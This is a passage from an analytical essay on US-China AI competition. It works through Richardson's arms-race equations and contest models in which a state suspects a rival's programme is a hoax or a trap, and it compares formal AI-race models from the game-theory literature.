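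His argument implies that the United States could slow down only briefly without China's agreement. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. A three-month lead would allow only three months of delay in total, and even a nine-month lead would allow less than a year.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it means to lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and drones. A small advantage on a benchmark matters only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter. He thinks Amodei assumes an advantage of that kind without showing how it would arise.

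Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. He sees the United States as hunting the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China catches hares by putting ordinary AI to use. The comparison assumes that neither country can build superintelligence without the other's help, which is part of what he needs to prove. If one country can, the American bet could pay off. His case is stronger if the stag is safe superintelligence, since carelessness by either country could put that out of reach for both.

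Some Americans suspect that China is trying to manipulate them into spending too little on AI, rather than too much. Doug Kelly, who runs a campaign group funded by Meta, claimed that Chinese propaganda was meant to persuade Americans to stop building data centres. Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that slowing down would help Beijing. An official who accepts these arguments will treat a call for restraint as a reason to keep building, much as Chinese newspapers treated Amodei's proposal.

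## How arms-race models change when a rival's programme may be bait

A government that suspects a rival's programme is bait still has to decide how much to spend. The best-known mathematical model of an arms race is little help, because in that model one country's arms always push up the other's. A model in which a country weighs the possible gain from racing against the cost can explain a refusal to race, although suspicion of a trap is a weaker reason to refuse than it seems.

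### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began describing the causes of war in equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the model as a pair of equations for the arms of two countries, x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the top equation is how fast country A's arms are growing. They grow faster when country B has more arms (ky) and slower when A already has many of its own (ax), an effect Richardson called fatigue. The constant g stands for A's grievances. The bottom equation does the same for B.

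Suppose k is 1, a is 2 and g is 10. A's arms stop changing when they equal half of B's arms plus 5, so A settles at 10 units if B holds 10, at 20 if B holds 30, and at 50 if B holds 90. However much B has built, A always responds to a further increase by building more. If both countries react strongly enough compared with their fatigue (kl is greater than ab), neither settles and both arsenals can grow without limit. Richardson thought such growth could lead to war, though Smith notes that in principle it could lead to bankruptcy.

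Fatigue depends on how heavily armed a country already is, not on what its leaders think of the rival, so it is not deliberate restraint, though it might look like it. To describe a government that ignores the rival's programme, a modeller would have to set k to zero, which would not explain the decision. The equations cannot account for Moscow's turn to cheaper countermeasures in 1987, while SDI continued.

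Richardson wrote that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They also leave out budgets, so economists who later used the model often added national income.

The evidence for Richardson's arms-race model is weak. Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew between 1908 and 1914 much as his equations predicted. But Smith points out that spending could have grown in the same way if each country's arms industry had been pushing for more, regardless of what the enemy spent. Most surveys have found little evidence that military spending follows stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted the model better than most rivals between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both tested nuclear weapons.

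### A race that a country can leave

In a contest model, each side's chance of winning a prize depends on its share of the total effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each unit of effort costs 1. If the rival's effort is x and the target's is y, the target wins with probability y/(x + y) and gains 100y/(x + y) − y on average.

The target should add effort until one more unit raises the expected prize by exactly what that unit costs. An extra unit raises it by about 100x/(x + y)². Setting this equal to 1 gives (x + y)² = 100x, so the best reply is:

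y = √(100x) − x

If the result is zero or less, the target should stay out. The numbers here and below are illustrations, not estimates of any real race.

| Rival's effort | Target's best reply | Target's chance of winning | Target's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When the rival raises its effort from 9 to 25, the target spends more, as Richardson's equations would predict. When the rival goes from 25 to 64, the target cuts back, and at 100 it stops spending altogether. The target's spending peaks when the two sides are level. While it is ahead, it responds to extra effort by spending more, because a small increase protects a likely win. Once it is behind, each further unit of spending raises its chance of winning too little to be worth the money.

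This gives a strong country a reason to commit itself early. Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, found that a favourite who can commit first will choose more effort than it would if both sides decided at once, because the extra effort discourages the underdog. An underdog who can commit first will choose less, since this saves it money and lets the favourite relax.

*Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) reports a laboratory experiment in which people behaved partly as the theory predicts. Favourites who moved first committed extra effort, and underdogs often chose the best reply. But together the players spent significantly more of the prize's value than the theory predicts for players who choose simultaneously. A laboratory contest with small stakes is very different from decision-making in a defence ministry, so the experiment shows only that people can follow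 the model's logic.

### Adding a hoax belief

Suppose the target suspects a hoax and believes the prize is worthless with probability p. The prize's expected value is then (1 − p) × 100, which replaces 100 in the formula for the best reply.

If the prize is worth 100 and the rival's effort is 25, a target with no doubts spends 25. If the target sees a 36 percent chance of a hoax, the prize's expected value falls to 64 and the best reply is √(64 × 25) − 25, or 15. At a 75 percent chance, the expected value is 25 and the best reply is zero, so the target quits even though it still sees a 25 percent chance that the programme is real.

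High stakes can outweigh these doubts. If the prize is worth 1,000, a target that sees a 75 percent chance of a hoax still values it at 250, and its best reply to a rival's effort of 25 is to spend about 54. That is less than the 133 it would spend if it had no doubts, but more than twice what a target with no doubts would spend on a prize worth 100. It would stay out only if it were at least 97.5 percent sure of a hoax. A government that thinks AI might decide the future balance of power could therefore be very sceptical of a rival's programme and still spend heavily.

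In this model, a 50 percent chance that a programme is useless has the same effect as halving the prize. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives reasons to expect a smaller prize. He does not dismiss AGI but doubts that it could let one country disarm another's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. The attacker could never test such a plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. A government that accepts this has reason to spend less on the race even if it expects AGI to work.

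Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that decisions depend on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. A leader who wrongly thinks AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence will act as though the prize were enormous.

The simple calculation does not hold if the government can wait. If a test next year might show whether the weapon works, doing some cheap research now and deciding later could be better than either 15 or 25. The calculation also assumes that the chance of a hoax does not depend on the rival's effort. If a larger programme is more likely to succeed, the government should doubt the programme less as the rival spends more.

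### Adding a trap

A rival's programme can be a trap only if the rival gains something when the target spends. Suppose the rival moves first and pays 1 for each unit of effort, while the target pays 3. The target might pay more because it has a smaller economy or worse access to technology, as Chinese AI companies do under American chip controls.

An extra unit of effort is now worthwhile for the target only if it returns at least 3, instead of 1, so the target's best reply to a rival effort of x becomes √(100x/3) − x. This falls to zero when x reaches 33.3.

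A rival that only wants to win can expect an average gain of √(300x) − x from spending x, once it allows for the target's reply. This gain rises until x reaches 33.3, where the target quits and the rival is certain to win. Any further spending would be wasted, so the rival spends 33.3 and takes the prize, for a net gain of 66.7.

Suppose the rival also values each unit of money the target spends as much as a unit of its own. The target's spending is three times its effort, or √(300x) − 3x. Adding this to the rival's gain gives 2√(300x) − 4x, which is highest when the rival's effort, x, is 18.75. The target replies with 6.25 units of effort, which also cost it 18.75.

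A rival might also run a programme that it knows is worthless but the target fully believes in. The rival then gains only from the target's spending. After its own costs, its net gain is √(300x) − 4x, where x is the amount it spends. This is largest when x is about 4.7.

| Rival's aim | Rival spends | Target spends | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the prize | 33.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Win the prize and drain the target | 18.75 | 18.75 | 1 |
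| Drain the target with a worthless programme | 4.7 | 23.4 | 5 |

A rival that is using its programme as bait limits its spending because, as Schelling recognised, the target will respond only if a response seems worth the cost. In this model, a rival that spends so much that nobody can compete is almost certainly trying to win. By that test, American companies' spending on AI, which is several times that of their Chinese rivals, looks more like an attempt to win than bait.

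However, modest spending is not good evidence of bait. If neither side can move first, a rival that only wants to win also spends 18.75, and the target again spends 18.75. Someone looking at the two budgets could not tell this ordinary competition from a trap.

### Why a trap belief may change nothing

In the example where the rival wants both to win and to drain the target, the target should still spend 18.75. This gives it a one in four chance of a prize worth 100, for an average net gain of 6.25. Learning that the rival welcomes this spending does not change the prize, the odds or the cost. Suspecting a trap should reduce the target's effort only if it also changes the target's estimate of one of those, for instance by making it doubt that the prize is real.

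The target's reply would also change if it hated being drained. Suppose it counts whatever the rival gains from the target's spending as an equal loss of its own. Each unit of effort then costs the target 6 instead of 3, and it quits as soon as the rival's effort reaches 16.7. A rival that knows this will spend 16.7 and take the whole prize. The rival then gains 83.3, compared with 75 when the target took part (including the satisfaction of draining it), and the target gets nothing. A government that refuses to race purely to spite a baiting rival may therefore leave that rival better off.

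A better way for the target to save money is to commit to a small effort before the rival decides. Its best choice is about 2.8 units, at a cost of 8.3, and the rival then replies with 13.9 instead of 18.75. The target's chance of winning falls from 25 to about 17 percent, but its average gain rises from 6.25 to 8.3 because it spends so much less. Like Dixit's underdog, a weaker country therefore has a reason to announce a low budget and keep to it, even if its leaders have never suspected a trap.

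The rival has to believe the commitment, though. A promise that the target can secretly break would not lead the rival to relax.

### What breaks the result

Heavy spending suggests honest motives only when the target's costs are higher than the rival's. If both sides pay 1 per unit, the rival spends 25 whether it only wants to win or also wants to drain the target, so the target can't infer its motives from its budget. With equal costs, the rival also gains nothing by moving first. Possajennikov's *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (2008) proves this for a broad class of two-player contests and shows that it no longer holds with three or more players.

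The rival must also care a good deal about draining the target. If it values each unit of the target's spending at less than a third of a unit of its own money, it still spends 33.3 and drives the target out. A mild wish to impose costs, like the one some American officials expressed about bombers, would therefore not change the rival's budget.

Secrecy is a more practical problem, because the target in this model sees exactly what the rival spends, while real governments announce projects they never fund and hide others. A rival could announce 18.75 and spend 5, and the target would respond to the announced figure. It could also announce 33.3 to scare the target away. Announced spending is therefore much weaker evidence than money already spent.

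The model also assumes that the rival is a single decision-maker with one aim, and that effort is useful only for winning. But a programme may survive because contractors and legislators profit from it, in which case it could be any size. Effort can also have other uses, so a target that would have built the data centres anyway loses little by building them during a race.

### What models of AI races include

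Most formal models of AI races are built to study when competition will make developers careless, not when it will exhaust them. In these models, going faster usually increases the risk of disaster rather than spending. A race cannot exhaust anyone if effort is free, so the models cannot represent bait unless someone adds a cost. They can still show what else a suspicious government should consider.

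*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds another team's success. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

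Suppose two teams are at full enmity and their capabilities range from 0 to 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises to about 67 percent, because two evenly matched teams each know that a small cut in safety could win the race. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to zero in the first case and about 42 percent in the second.

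The model does not include bluffing, but its formulas suggest what a bluff could do. When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.8, it accepts a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the other team exaggerates its progress and convinces the leader that the lead is only 0.3, the leader accepts a 70 percent risk. Bait in AI could therefore make a rival reckless without costing the rival any money, but the team that set the bait would also suffer in a disaster.

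In Armstrong and colleagues' model, no team can leave the race, since even a team that takes every precaution is still competing. The teams differ in capability, but competing doesn't drain their resources, and no team doubts what the others want.

### The "Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American crash programme to build superintelligence. The trap in their title is the race, not a lure set by a rival. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both points but argue that these assumptions make racing too dangerous.

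If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Losing control of such a superintelligence would also threaten the United States. Even if control held, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their own country, and American democracy might not survive.

They conclude that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Supporters of the race often present it as one. According to the LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, these supporters reason that they would like to stop but nobody can, because someone else, especially China, would carry on. In a trust dilemma, by contrast, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

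Katzke and Futerman use example payoffs in which each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine, so even poor verification might be enough to justify holding back.

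The conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth only 3, each side would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would hold back. The paper also describes a case in which a government would choose to race. The government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers both outcomes equally bad.

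The argument applies only to people who accept its assumptions. Someone who agrees with Fearon that nuclear deterrence would survive has less reason to race, but also less reason to fear that racing would provoke an attack.

### Formal work of 2025 and 2026

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how the same race can be either kind of dilemma. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Suppose the first to reach AGI gains 100 and the other 40, and that a country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. Speeding up then raises its expected gain by 15, a quarter of the difference between 100 and 40. If the expected harm from rushing is less than 15, both countries rush. If it is more, both can keep to the normal pace, provided each expects the other to.

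A longer version of the model includes the returns countries earn from AI before they reach AGI. Suppose the expected harm is 5 and there is a 90 percent chance each year that nobody reaches AGI. The two countries can then keep to the normal pace if it earns each of them at least 1.1 a year more than rushing would. This is the closest the model comes to including the cost of an exhausting race, since a country that wastes money by hurrying would earn lower returns. But Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries are identical and hold the same beliefs. Neither can drop out, because even the normal pace leads to AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

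In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two unequal states that each choose whether to pause or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they race and win. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas imply that each will pause alongside the other if the harm from losing control of superintelligence is at least 1.6 times the value of winning safely. A state will pause while its rival races only if the harm is at least 8.9 times that value. Between those figures, a state will pause only if it trusts its rival to pause too.

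Greater technological uncertainty makes restraint easier. Doubling it lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, this uncertainty only makes the result depend less on speed, and some state always wins, even if both pause. It therefore doesn't represent a belief that the technology is a hoax, although they describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible.

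Their model also reverses a result of the contest model, in which the state that is behind cuts back. When one state has a clear lead in their model, there is a range of harms at which the leader pauses and the laggard races. The results differ because each unit of effort uses up resources in the contest model, so a laggard with poor chances gives up. If the laggard risks only a shared catastrophe, it may gamble on catching up.

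In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh come closest to modelling doubt about a rival's motives. They describe two firms that advance a dangerous technology until they choose to stop for good. A firm compares the growth in profits from advancing with the risk of a disaster that would end all profits. If advancing raises its future profits by 5 percent a year and the risk of disaster is 3 percent, it continues. When the risk passes 5 percent, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too.

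If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither continues far past the point where the other stops. But a firm may fear that its rival is the kind that never stops. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

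Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause while safety research catches up, then resume. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 4 percent a year, and safety research advances at half their top speed. Advancing only as fast as safety research is then at least as profitable as racing once the yearly risk from racing reaches 2 percent. At moderate levels of risk, the firms may still race if each expects the other to. Restraint is harder if firms can hide new models before release, because one can build a lead before its rival notices.

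| Model | Can a side leave the race? | Can effort cost one side more? | Can a side doubt the other's motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's equations | No | Only through different levels of fatigue | No |
| The contest model above | Yes | Yes | Yes, once hoax and trap beliefs are added |
| Armstrong and colleagues | No | No, but capabilities differ | No |
| Katzke and Futerman | Yes | No | Only whether the rival will hold back |
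| Abraham and colleagues | No, only slow down | No | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | It can pause, but may still win | No, but capabilities differ | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, for good | No | Only whether the rival will ever stop |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, for a time | No | No |

In *Racing to Ruin*, distrust makes a firm race, because a firm that thinks its rival will never stop sees no point in stopping alone. Suspecting a hoax has the opposite effect, since a government that thinks its rival's programme is empty spends less. Governments may hold both suspicions at once, because a rival could be exaggerating what it has built while still intending to carry on. None of these AI race models combines the two suspicions, and none includes the costs that a baiting rival would be trying to raise.
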